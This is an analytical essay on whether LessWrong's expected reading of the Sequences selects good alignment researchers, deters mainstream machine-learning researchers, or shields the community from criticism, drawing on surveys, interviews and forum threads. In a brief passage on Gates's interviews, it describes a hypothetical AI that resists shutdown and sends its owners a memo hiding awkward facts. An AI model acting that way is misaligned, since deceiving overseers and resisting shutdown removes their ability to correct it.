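If the reading selects or produces serious contributors, some of them should mention it when asked how they got into the field. In 2020, Open Philanthropy (Open Phil), a large grantmaking foundation, asked 217 people what had mattered most on their way into "longtermist priority work", which aims to improve the long-run future and includes work on risks from AI. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, reported the answers in a series of posts.

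Respondents first listed influences in their own words. They then rated a list of 34 organizations, written works and places for discussion that the foundation had chosen. The list separated LessWrong from the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing. Depending on the measure, organizations received about 60% to 70% of the credit, written works 20% to 30%, and forums and local groups 10% to 20%. When Rose also counted conversations and other direct contact with particular people, that contact received roughly 30% of the credit and written works about 15%.

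Written works were a minor influence overall, but Yudkowsky's were among the most important of them. Open Phil named him, along with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer, as a writer who seemed to have influenced the respondents more than some entire organizations. LessWrong, excluding his essays, scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others. Communities and works associated with LessWrong's style of rationality also tended to draw more negative reactions than the rest of the list, even when their overall effect was strongly positive.

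This is decent evidence that the essays brought some valued people into the field, or helped them once they were there. It is much weaker evidence that the reading is a good filter. The foundation chose respondents because it already expected them to do a lot of good, so the survey has no comparison group of people who read the same essays and achieved little. It also leaves out anyone the essays put off. And even if a book inspires many people who choose to read it, it may not be a sensible requirement for others.

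The answers also depended on how the foundation asked. Local groups came first or tied for first when respondents named influences unprompted, but fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Among 50 respondents whose answers Rose examined closely, about a fifth first named one organization, work or discussion group as a top influence, then preferred a different one when they saw the list. Rose suspected that people who see a name and the question "did this help you?" sometimes report whether they like it rather than whether it helped, as effort justification would also predict.

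A broader survey, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, put personal contact even higher. It asked people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, what had most improved their ability to have a positive impact. Personal contacts were the most common answer at 38.7%, just ahead of the website of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours at 37.1%. Books about effective altruism came to 21.5%. Most respondents didn't work on AI, so the figures are only a rough guide to alignment researchers.

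LessWrong's 2024 survey suggests that most people who finish the Sequences don't work on AI. Of the 111 respondents who had read all or nearly all of the essays, at least 70 (63%) did not name AI as their field of work or study, since only 41 respondents in the whole survey did. This isn't surprising for a book about reasoning in general, but it means that finishing the Sequences is clearer evidence of a newcomer's interest in LessWrong than of an ability to do alignment research.

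Some members believe that the essays produce better researchers. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the Sequences by far the best long text for someone who wants to start working on alignment, and complained that most of their conversations with people new to the subject consisted of summarizing the essays. Nobody seems to have tested this belief by comparing the research of people who read the Sequences with that of people who didn't. The karma figures from LessWrong's surveys are no substitute, because the members who award karma have often read the essays too.

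A fair comparison would take published alignment papers, ask their authors what they had read before entering the field, and have outside experts rate the papers without knowing the answers. The result could still mislead, because authors who entered the field without the Sequences may have needed stronger research skills to be noticed. Their papers could then be better on average even if the essays help everyone who reads them. To avoid that problem, researchers would have to follow newcomers from the day they arrive, including those who leave.

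## Does the reading requirement keep mainstream researchers away?

To show that the reading requirement keeps mainstream researchers away, someone would have to find researchers from established fields who wanted to join LessWrong's discussions of alignment, learned how much members expected them to read, and left because of it. Their own explanations wouldn't quite prove that the reading was the reason, since people can say they lack time as a polite way to decline. A randomized experiment would be better. LessWrong could invite machine-learning researchers to post an objection to some alignment argument, and send a random half of them the usual guide with its recommended reading and the other half a one-page primer. If 10% of the guide group and 15% of the primer group went on to post, about 700 invitations of each kind would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

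Several people have asked machine-learning researchers what they think of AI safety, but none of them tracked researchers who encountered the expected reading and left. Their results are still useful, because a reading list can only put off someone who has heard of AI safety, takes it seriously and looks for a place to discuss it.

A researcher who gives up on LessWrong because of the reading may still publish alignment papers at conferences, in which case only the forum loses anything. It is much worse if the researcher drops the subject, because the field then loses a contributor.

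### How many researchers get as far as the reading?

Most machine-learning researchers had probably never encountered LessWrong's reading list in early 2022. That February and March, Vael Gates, who studies how AI researchers think about risk, interviewed 97 of them. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. LessWrong's reading expectations can hardly have directly driven away the 59% who hadn't heard of alignment.

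Gates has answers from 55 of the 97 researchers on whether they would work on alignment, and 13 of them were potentially interested. If a reading list had turned away all 13, that would explain the absence of 13% of the group. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, but if the other 42 had been just as open, there would have been about ten more. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the reading could have turned away no more than about 24% of the group.

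But those few people matter most, and nearly all of them said they would need to learn more about the problem, or have a more specific research question or some professional incentive. Someone who wants to learn more about alignment might well go to LessWrong and find 40 hours of essays on reasoning. The reading list could therefore seriously hinder the most likely contributors while making no difference to everyone else.

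The reading requirement could also keep researchers away indirectly. If members write mainly for people who have done the reading, their arguments may never reach other researchers, who then have no reason to visit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes much of the existing thinking on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) as informally written and non-technical. According to its preface, no known technical research agenda explicitly discussed such a risk from AI at length. A machine-learning researcher who became curious in 2019 would have found mostly essays. A shorter reading list wouldn't have solved that problem, because the technical writing this researcher wanted was scarce.

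### A conversation instead of a book

Gates's interviewees didn't have to read anything first. Gates explained the arguments aloud, using an imaginary AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximize profit without exploiting anyone. The first argument was that such a system might pursue something other than what its owners meant, since nobody knows how to turn human values into mathematics. The second was instrumental convergence, though Gates didn't use the term. The system might notice that its plans fail when people shut it down, and if it needs its owners' approval, it could send them a one-page memo that leaves out the awkward facts.

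Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the second argument said the same of that one. These counts are generous because they include people who changed their minds or also raised objections. Among researchers who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 (roughly 53%) accepted the first argument, compared with 62% of those who had heard of it. Many researchers could evidently follow a central argument and agree with it the first time they heard it.

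Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Nearly everyone replied when Gates followed up, so the results don't reflect only the most enthusiastic participants. But Gates had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed, and some people may have given favorable answers because they liked the interviewer. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs also doesn't necessarily mean that they agreed with the arguments.

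Even so, the result counts against the view that newcomers need a long course of reading before a discussion with them is worthwhile. A defender of the reading could rightly reply that understanding an argument is much easier than adding to it. The drop from 51% to 15% also suggests that changing what people do is harder than changing what they think, but more essays on reasoning seem unlikely to close that gap.

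Marius Hobbhahn had a similar experience while working on a doctorate in Tübingen, Germany. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other PhD students. Most people were more open than Hobbhahn had expected and asked how they could contribute, but they rarely changed what they worked on. Many preferred to describe their existing research in a way that made it sound more like AI safety.

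Hobbhahn found that PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even ones that no journal had reviewed. Papers are often longer than blog posts, so length can't have been what bothered them. The Sequences are blog posts, so a busy postdoc could still ignore a version half as long.

People also listened more when Hobbhahn began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what goes on inside a neural network, than when he began with human extinction. Extinction often came up anyway, but after half an hour on other topics.

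A newer LessWrong member commented on Hobbhahn's post that searching for some of the community's terms brought up only LessWrong and blog posts, while other terms already had a different meaning in academic work. Gasarch had the same trouble with LessWrong's vocabulary. The commenter added that professors and others working on interpretability were puzzled that alignment researchers seemed to draw so few connections to their papers. Hobbhahn had also noticed this, and thought the safety community sometimes reinvented academic work.

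Hobbhahn gives impressions rather than counts, and was judging conversations in which he made the case himself. The handful of professors in these conversations were among the most dismissive. In Gates's interviews, however, the researchers who accepted the arguments had notably higher h-indices than those who didn't. (Someone with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Gates had h-indices for 87 people, so these interviews are probably the better guide. Eminent researchers may be easier to interest than Hobbhahn's experience suggests, though perhaps not when the person presenting the arguments is a PhD student with a poster.

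### What machine-learning researchers liked reading

Conversations don't show how researchers would react to the texts the community recommends. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) tested this on a small scale. They randomly selected researchers who had papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021 and paid them to go through eight introductory pieces, some of which were recorded talks with transcripts. About 28 people rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The whole set took three and a half hours, about a tenth of the minimum time for the Sequences.

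The table gives the order on each question, from best to worst. Pieces that Gates and Burns grouped together share a range.

| Piece | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, a talk on what AI researchers think | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
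| John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, a talk on current alignment work | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, a talk on power-seeking AI | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell are all established machine-learning or AI researchers. The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith are popular among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns thought they were great, but the pieces ranked in the bottom three overall. Readers repeatedly said they wanted realism, empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers, and that they disliked philosophical approaches and talk of existential risk.

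With so few readers, the exact order means little. Steinhardt's series had an average liking score of 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would turn up 29% of the time if readers liked the two equally. The calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both pieces, so comparing each person's two scores would be a more sensitive test. The divide between the top and bottom of the table is more believable because it appears on all three questions.

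Several people who replied to the study thought the readers might have been rejecting the content rather than the style. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and only the last of the four spends much time on risks from AI. One commenter pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Carlsmith and Cotra argue directly that AI could be catastrophic, which is harder to get a skeptic to like. But Gates's talk is about alignment and existential risk throughout, and it came second. It may have helped that the talk describes what other researchers said in interviews, so skeptics could hear their own objections in it.

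Another commenter suspected that status explained much of the result. The readers could see who had written each piece, and a claim that seems deep from a famous professor may seem speculative from a stranger. Gates agreed that readers' view of an author's expertise probably mattered, but Gates's own talk did surprisingly well even though Gates isn't an AI researcher. Everyone was also told to go through the pieces in the same order, so a bad impression of Carlsmith's talk could have affected how they rated Cotra's essay, which came next.

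Researchers could separate these explanations by writing a technical and a philosophical version of the same argument for existential risk, then putting a well-known name on half the copies of each and an unknown name on the rest. The standard error of 0.2 implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.1 points around the average. With that much variation, 150 readers split evenly among the four combinations should be enough to detect a half-point effect of either style or name.

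None of the eight pieces comes from the Sequences, so how well the results carry over depends on what the readers disliked. They would probably like the Sequences even less if they disliked philosophical writing by someone outside machine learning, because the Sequences contain ten times as much of it. If they disliked the focus on existential risk, most of the Sequences would be fine, because few of the essays are about that. The ratings and complaints can't show how many readers would have kept going for 40 hours without pay.

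### Unfamiliar terms and unconvinced experts

Three years after Gates's interviews, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported how well AI experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses. The rest of the mailing list included about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, England. Everyone had postgraduate-level experience of machine learning or a published paper.

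These are the shares who had never heard of a term, or had heard of it and knew nothing more:

| Term | All respondents | Academics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |

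Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Empirical risk minimization, Markov random fields and logistic regression come from ordinary machine learning. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

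These numbers are weak evidence that the community's ideas reach only people who do its reading. Instrumental convergence spread largely through Bostrom's book and forums like LessWrong, while scalable oversight comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by machine-learning researchers that Hobbhahn found useful to send to academics. If the forum's reading were the main barrier, scalable oversight should be much better known. But it was unfamiliar to 58% of respondents, compared with 63% for instrumental convergence, and a gap of five points could easily be chance. Experts also don't know every term in their own subject. Standard textbooks cover empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, yet 43% of respondents knew nothing about it beyond perhaps the name.

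People could also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

Field found that people who knew the terms were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (−0.23 squared).

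Field thinks some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, anything that makes the research harder to get into, including a long reading list, leaves more experts unconvinced. But the causation could just as well run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who don't.

The safety researchers in the sample account for part of the link. The published percentages fit a group of 86 people who stated their occupation, eight of them in AI safety. Those eight gave an average rating of 1.29 out of 5 to the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or four people, agreed. If all eight safety researchers were among the 26, then four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points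 to 19. With only 18 people on one side of the comparison, some of the remaining gap may be due to chance.

To see whether reading would change respondents' minds, Field randomly assigned each of them one of four short texts: Russell on alignment, a famous warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people are skeptical because they haven't seen the arguments. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past it, about 22 for each text.

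Gates's interviewees seem to have changed their views more than Field's participants did, but Gates asked people whether they had changed, while Field compared answers from before and after. People may overestimate how much a good conversation changed them. An interviewer can also respond to each listener's own objections, which a fixed text cannot do.

Both explanations of the link are probably partly right, but neither supports asking researchers to read the Sequences. If experts are skeptical because they don't know a few ideas, someone can explain those ideas in an hour. Experts who haven't learned the ideas because they are skeptical won't spend 40 hours reading about them.

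People interested in AI safety were presumably more likely to answer Field's survey, so the share of all machine-learning researchers who didn't know the terms was probably higher than the table shows.

### Other reasons to stay away

Many researchers disagreed with the community about how soon advanced AI would arrive, or whether it ever would. In Gates's interviews, 22% thought humanity would never build AI with the general abilities of a person. None of those who held that view throughout was interested in working on alignment, while 22% of those who expected such systems were interested or already doing it. The later people expected the systems to come, the less interested they were. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that such AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many experts seem to think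 the risks deserve concern, though not necessarily from them.

Career pressure is a separate obstacle, because it stops people who are already convinced. The academics Hobbhahn met knew that they had to publish and collect citations, and that colleagues might not take safety research seriously. Hiring committees don't count the karma that a successful LessWrong post earns. These academics cared most about finding a way to combine safety with an academic career. Hobbhahn had the most success when suggesting a topic close to their existing work, such as interpretability for someone who already worked on neural networks.

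The alignment community has often made it harder for mainstream researchers to engage by not publishing where academics look. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't write for machine-learning venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they usually said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. A better reason is that conferences are slow. Hobbhahn, who by then ran the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which is a long time in AI.

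LessWrong also has a poor reputation among academics. Krueger said that until recently most of them wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written on LessWrong that some established researchers think the forum's members are very confident but know little. These are the impressions of two well-placed people rather than survey results, but they fit the complaints that Gates and Burns collected.

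Money is a less convincing explanation. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, but Open Phil, now called Coefficient Giving, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. Academics usually work on what grants will fund. Computing power is harder for them to get, since training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialized chips. That may push some of them into companies, where they can still work on alignment.

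A researcher may also have the wrong expertise. One commenter described academics who study human values and are excited to hear that AI should be aligned with those values. When they ask whether safety researchers would respect what they know about the psychology or economics of values, the commenter has to tell them probably not. They would need technical knowledge of machine learning to be accepted, and finishing the Sequences wouldn't help.

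Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, found a related divide inside the field. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or AI ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments and interviews. AI ethics is the neighboring field that deals mainly with existing harms, such as discrimination. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to such research, at 2.6, and lack of funding second, at 2.3. They rated uncertainty about the methods at 1.6 and harm to their careers at 0.93. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least.

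Bo and colleagues didn't ask about forums or background reading, so their results are only suggestive here. These researchers are evidently shortest of time, and 40 hours of essays would take up a lot of it. The low score for careers doesn't necessarily contradict Hobbhahn, because most respondents had come through a conference on safe and ethical AI and so had already found a way to work in the field. Anyone who had stayed out for the sake of their career was unlikely to be there. Some of the interviewees described heavy pressure. One student, whose adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores and reaching human-level AI, planned to fit what mattered into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

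How people define AI safety also affects who counts as missing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic risks and other harms. Such a boundary would exclude someone who makes medical AI more reliable, however much they had read. Hobbhahn met many academics who thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Hobbhahn considered this a misunderstanding that the community had failed to clear up, but some of those academics may have been using a broader definition.

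According to Bo and colleagues, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: open confrontation, disengagement, separate coexistence, and critical attempts to connect the fields. An analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that the two fields are mostly separate, with fragile connections between them. Conference reviewers don't ask anyone to read the Sequences, so the reading can't easily explain a split among published papers, and differences in values probably explain more of it.

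Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined those values from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company.

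In that story, the reading brings the student in and teaches them what the community cares about. An established researcher who shares the community's interest in safe AI but not its other concerns could finish every essay and still feel out of place. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the people inside the community, so their account can't show how many others stayed out. When someone posted the beginning of the paper on LessWrong, a reader replied that it was fairly hard to read and that they couldn't find the main takeaway, which suggests that academic prose can put off community members too.

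### What the data can separate from the reading

The most important reason mainstream researchers stayed out of alignment research was probably disagreement about AI's future, followed by career incentives. These two reasons affected the most people in the interviews and conversations, and would have applied even if LessWrong had never existed. The choice of venues comes next, and is partly a career matter too. The forum's reputation may be as important, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Funding comes last, at least since large private donors arrived.

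| Explanation | Main evidence | Can the data tell it apart from reading burden? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | 40 of 95 interviewees never called the alignment argument valid | Yes, because Gates explained the argument aloud |
| Career incentives | Academics agreed with Hobbhahn but kept their research topics | Mostly, though a new topic would also have meant more reading |
| Venues | Academics ignored blog posts and took papers seriously | From the hours of reading, yes, but not from the style of the writing |
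| Reputation | Krueger's and Saphra's accounts of academics' suspicion | No |
| Funding | Little federal money, but large private grants | Yes, though the evidence is thin |

Reputation is the hardest factor to separate from the reading requirement because the requirement may be part of its cause. A professor who raises an objection and hears that the answer is in half a million words by the forum's founder could reasonably be reminded of a religion. That professor might leave without reading a page, and would then say it was because LessWrong seemed like a cult, not because the reading was too long. A survey with questions only about the time the reading takes would miss this effect.

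Since 2019, AI safety's share of the papers at the leading machine-learning conferences has grown about 28-fold, which also makes it unlikely that the reading was the main obstacle to entering the field. LessWrong didn't relax its expectations in that time, and its moderators tightened them in 2023. But AI became much more capable, which made the risks easier to imagine and the subject more respectable. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. People who have read the Sequences surely wrote some of the new papers, but a requirement that kept most researchers out of the field should have slowed this growth, and there is little sign that it did.

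None of those authors had to enter the field through LessWrong, however. The field could have gained thousands of mainstream researchers even if nearly all of those who looked at the forum left.

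## Does the reading requirement shield the community's views from criticism?

When researchers look at LessWrong and leave, its members don't hear their objections. This raises a serious criticism of the reading norm. If members listen only to people who have read half a million words, and mostly sympathizers get that far, then agreement among members is weak evidence that their views are true.

### Agreement among the people who finish

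Imagine that 1,000 people start the Sequences. Before they begin, 300 lean toward the community's views on AI and 700 do not. Half of the 300 finish, but only 5% of the 700 do:

300 × 50% = 150

700 × 5% = 35

150 ÷ (150 + 35) = 81%.

Support is 30% among those who started and 81% among those who finished, although nobody changed their mind. Someone who met only the finishers might think the essays were very persuasive.

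The real finishing rates are unknown, and the effect is smaller if the two rates are closer together. At 30% and 20%, only 39% of finishers would agree.

The essays could also persuade people. If 10 of the 35 skeptics who finished changed their minds, agreement would rise by only five percentage points, to 160 out of 185 (86%), although converting more than a quarter of the skeptics would be impressive. The share of initial skeptics who changed their minds would be a better test of the arguments. Even the skeptics who finished would be a skewed sample, since a skeptic who reads for 40 hours is probably more open to persuasion than one who gives up.

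Other fields with long training also select for people who already agree with their basic claims. Most people with a doctorate in theology probably believed in God before they enrolled. Chemists have presumably selected themselves too, but they can point to experiments instead of counting how many of them agree. The charge that required reading shields views from criticism matters most for claims that nobody can test yet, such as what a machine far more capable than humans would do. People often rely on what the best-read people think about such claims.

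### What the moderators tell critics

In LessWrong's April 2023 policy post, the moderator Raemon admitted that there is "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and mentioned the danger of groupthink, but also thought that much of the criticism was careless or repeated points members had already discussed at length. In the draft FAQ for rejected users, the moderators called the echo chamber a real risk and said they tried hard not to reject submissions just because they disagreed. They advised critics to show that they understood why members held a position before arguing against those reasons.

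One commenter wanted the draft to distinguish between repeating an argument that members have already answered and challenging a basic assumption. The commenter wrote that newcomers should know challenges are welcome, even if members are tired of hearing that the "no free lunch" theorems make general intelligence impossible. (These theorems show that no learning method beats every other across all possible problems.) Someone replied that the draft already covered this by asking people to acknowledge what others had said. Someone objected that a person with a new and good argument shouldn't have to do this, and was asked how that person would know the argument was new.

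That is a fair point about novelty, but an argument can be good even if its author doesn't know who made it before. A moderator who knows the earlier discussions can also tell much faster than a newcomer whether the argument is new. Another moderator was less demanding, commenting that some people can say valuable things without much reading and that no amount of reading seems to help others.

Some newcomers accused members of the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic in which someone buries an opponent in more arguments than anyone could answer. One moderator conceded that telling someone who came to debate one point that they must absorb the Sequences looks "pretty gishgallopy at first glance", and added, "Alas, that's just how it is." The moderator also conceded that members have many separate arguments for an AI catastrophe, so refuting one won't make them drop the conclusion.

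A small calculation shows how frustrating this can be. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If a catastrophe could happen by any of five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the total probability is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, and a critic who rules out one route lowers it only to 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. But if a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.8⁵ = 33%, and ruling out any one of them lowers it to zero. Members are entitled to dismiss a single good objection as minor only if their case has the first structure, and critics dispute that it does.

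The draft FAQ also promised that rejected submissions would stay visible, but the page for them didn't exist yet, and a commenter who tried the link got an error. The moderators had it running by early May 2023. When a member asked them to remove one especially offensive comment from *[New] Rejected Content Section*, they left it up, partly because sorting out such cases would take too long. According to *Sator's quick takes*, the page had most of the rejected posts and comments by April 2025, though Sator suspected the moderators held back ideas they considered dangerous to spread.

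So the moderators have largely kept their promise, but most of the people a rejected criticism is aimed at probably don't browse the page and won't see it.

### When is "you haven't read it" a fair answer?

Philosophers and atheist writers have argued over a very similar reply. After Richard Dawkins published *The God Delusion* in 2006, reviewers complained that he knew too little theology. The biologist PZ Myers called this complaint the "courtier's reply". In his parody of "The Emperor's New Clothes", a courtier scolds Dawkins for ignoring the learned works on the emperor's clothes, though nobody needs to read them to see that the emperor is naked.

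Defenders of theology can answer that this assumes what it needs to prove, because some theologians argue for God's existence and a critic ought to deal with their best arguments. Each side has a point about some books. An atheist can ignore a treatise on the Trinity that takes God's existence for granted, but not a book that argues God exists.

"You haven't read it" is a fair reply when a member names the passage that answers the objection. If a newcomer says that a sufficiently intelligent machine would surely be kind, a member can link to an explanation of the orthogonality thesis and say which step the newcomer has missed. The newcomer can read the explanation in minutes and, if it fails, explain why.

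Answering a critic with "Read the Sequences" is unfair because it points to the whole work without saying which part answers the criticism. The reading takes the critic 40 hours, and the member hasn't committed to any particular answer. The reply is also almost impossible to refute, since the member can tell a critic who is still unconvinced after reading that they must have misunderstood something. It is fair when the critic makes a claim about the whole work, such as that Yudkowsky never considers some possibility, because that critic does need to have read it.

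In 2012 a member suggested much the same rule, that people should link to the particular post that covers a point instead of replying "read the sequences". The moderators' stock rejection messages from 2023 don't quite meet this standard. In the message for writers who ignore earlier discussion, the moderators don't identify that discussion, and they advise writers who can't find it to ask in an open thread. Yet in the same message they tell writers to make clear whose position they are arguing against, preferably with a link. The stock message alone is not a fair answer to a critic, though it becomes one if a moderator adds a personal note with the relevant post.

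Sometimes the original argument is too vague for anyone to name the right passage. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses sympathy for skeptics who constantly hear that they aren't engaging with the arguments for AI risk. Its author thinks people often expect more clarity and rigor from critics than from the arguments they criticize.

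### A critic who had done the reading

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. People had kept asking GiveWell about it. He had read "the vast majority" of the Sequences, enjoyed them and found little to disagree with. But he didn't think they showed that their author was unusually rational, just as enjoyable essays about good basketball players wouldn't show that their author could play.

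Karnofsky had kept out of the debate for a long time because he thought he might not understand the subject well enough. Some of the institute's supporters had dismissed his objections as "layman's misunderstandings". By 2012 he had talked to many of them and read everything they recommended as relevant, and he still hadn't found a clear response to his three main objections:

- Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design of a "friendly" superintelligent AI, he put the chance of disaster at over 90%. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
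- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. Google Maps is a tool, which works out a good route and displays it for the user to accept or ignore. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work like this too, and would be much safer.
- The institute's scenario needed more things to happen in a particular way than it first appeared. This is the opposite of the moderators' later picture of many separate arguments.

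Supporters had given him specific papers to read on the question of tools and agents, but one paper's definition of AI already included having goals and acting on them, which was what he disputed. Referring a critic to a specific passage is not enough if the passage doesn't answer the objection.

Members received *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* very well. It became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's page on its author, Holden Karnofsky. One commenter wrote that the institute desperately needed to hire someone like him. Another pointed out that the institute had neglected standard advice on running a nonprofit, and asked whether it was also neglecting the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

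Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute hadn't answered in clear writing. Yudkowsky began *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* by thanking Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of detailed criticism, but didn't accept the argument. He thought a tool would have hidden dangers too, and that making one safe would take the same kind of experts.

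Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. In 2012 he had assumed that if few experts endorsed the institute's arguments, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to share. After moving to San Francisco, he met more people who worked on AI, and most of their colleagues seemed uninterested in the question without having definite reasons to dismiss it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he described the response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic change. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but at least one prominent researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing.

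He also saw no AI researchers using his argument about tools, and newer methods such as reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than he had thought. MIRI had fixed some of the organizational faults he had named, including a lack of focus.

This case is good evidence that members would listen to a critic, even one who told donors not to give. But Karnofsky had done nearly all the reading, and his organization influenced where people donated. His reception doesn't show how members would have treated the same objections from a stranger who had read only ten essays.

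Karnofsky's change of mind doesn't clearly support the reading requirement either. The Sequences and the recommended papers left him unconvinced, and he was moved largely by how people outside the community reacted to Bostrom's book. He thought Bostrom's message was very similar to the institute's but clearer and more careful. If his case is typical, better writing would persuade more critics than a longer reading list would.

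### Polite to critics, slow to change

In 2012, a LessWrong member opened a thread called "Our Phyg Is Not Exclusive Enough" ("phyg" is a disguised spelling of "cult") because they wanted the community to insist more firmly on the Sequences. One reply said that LessWrong "deals politely with intelligent criticism, but it rarely internalizes it." The commenter couldn't remember the community ever repudiating a major point in the Sequences, but thought that some points in such a long work should have turned out to be wrong. The commenter said a few had just dropped out of use.

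Karnofsky's case partly fits this description. The institute accepted his criticism of how it was run, but Yudkowsky rejected the criticism of its central theory. That doesn't prove anyone was closed-minded, since Karnofsky himself eventually lost confidence in the argument about tools. A community that rarely changes its mind may be stubborn, or it may have been right. To tell which, someone would have to examine how members responded to criticisms that later turned out to be correct.

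Individual members did criticize the Sequences, some of them in that same thread. Several found the essays on the nature of morality weak or confusing. A reader who knew quantum mechanics thought Yudkowsky had stopped learning the subject before reaching density matrices (a more general way to describe quantum states), and that his conclusions therefore depended on arbitrary assumptions. The person who started the thread replied that people who share a background can still disagree, and mentioned members who had read everything and raised interesting criticisms.

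Newcomers can easily miss those disagreements, because they may read the 2015 book without ever seeing the old comment threads. Textbook authors can revise a chapter when specialists object, but members who recommend a fixed set of essays pass on the disputed parts with the rest.

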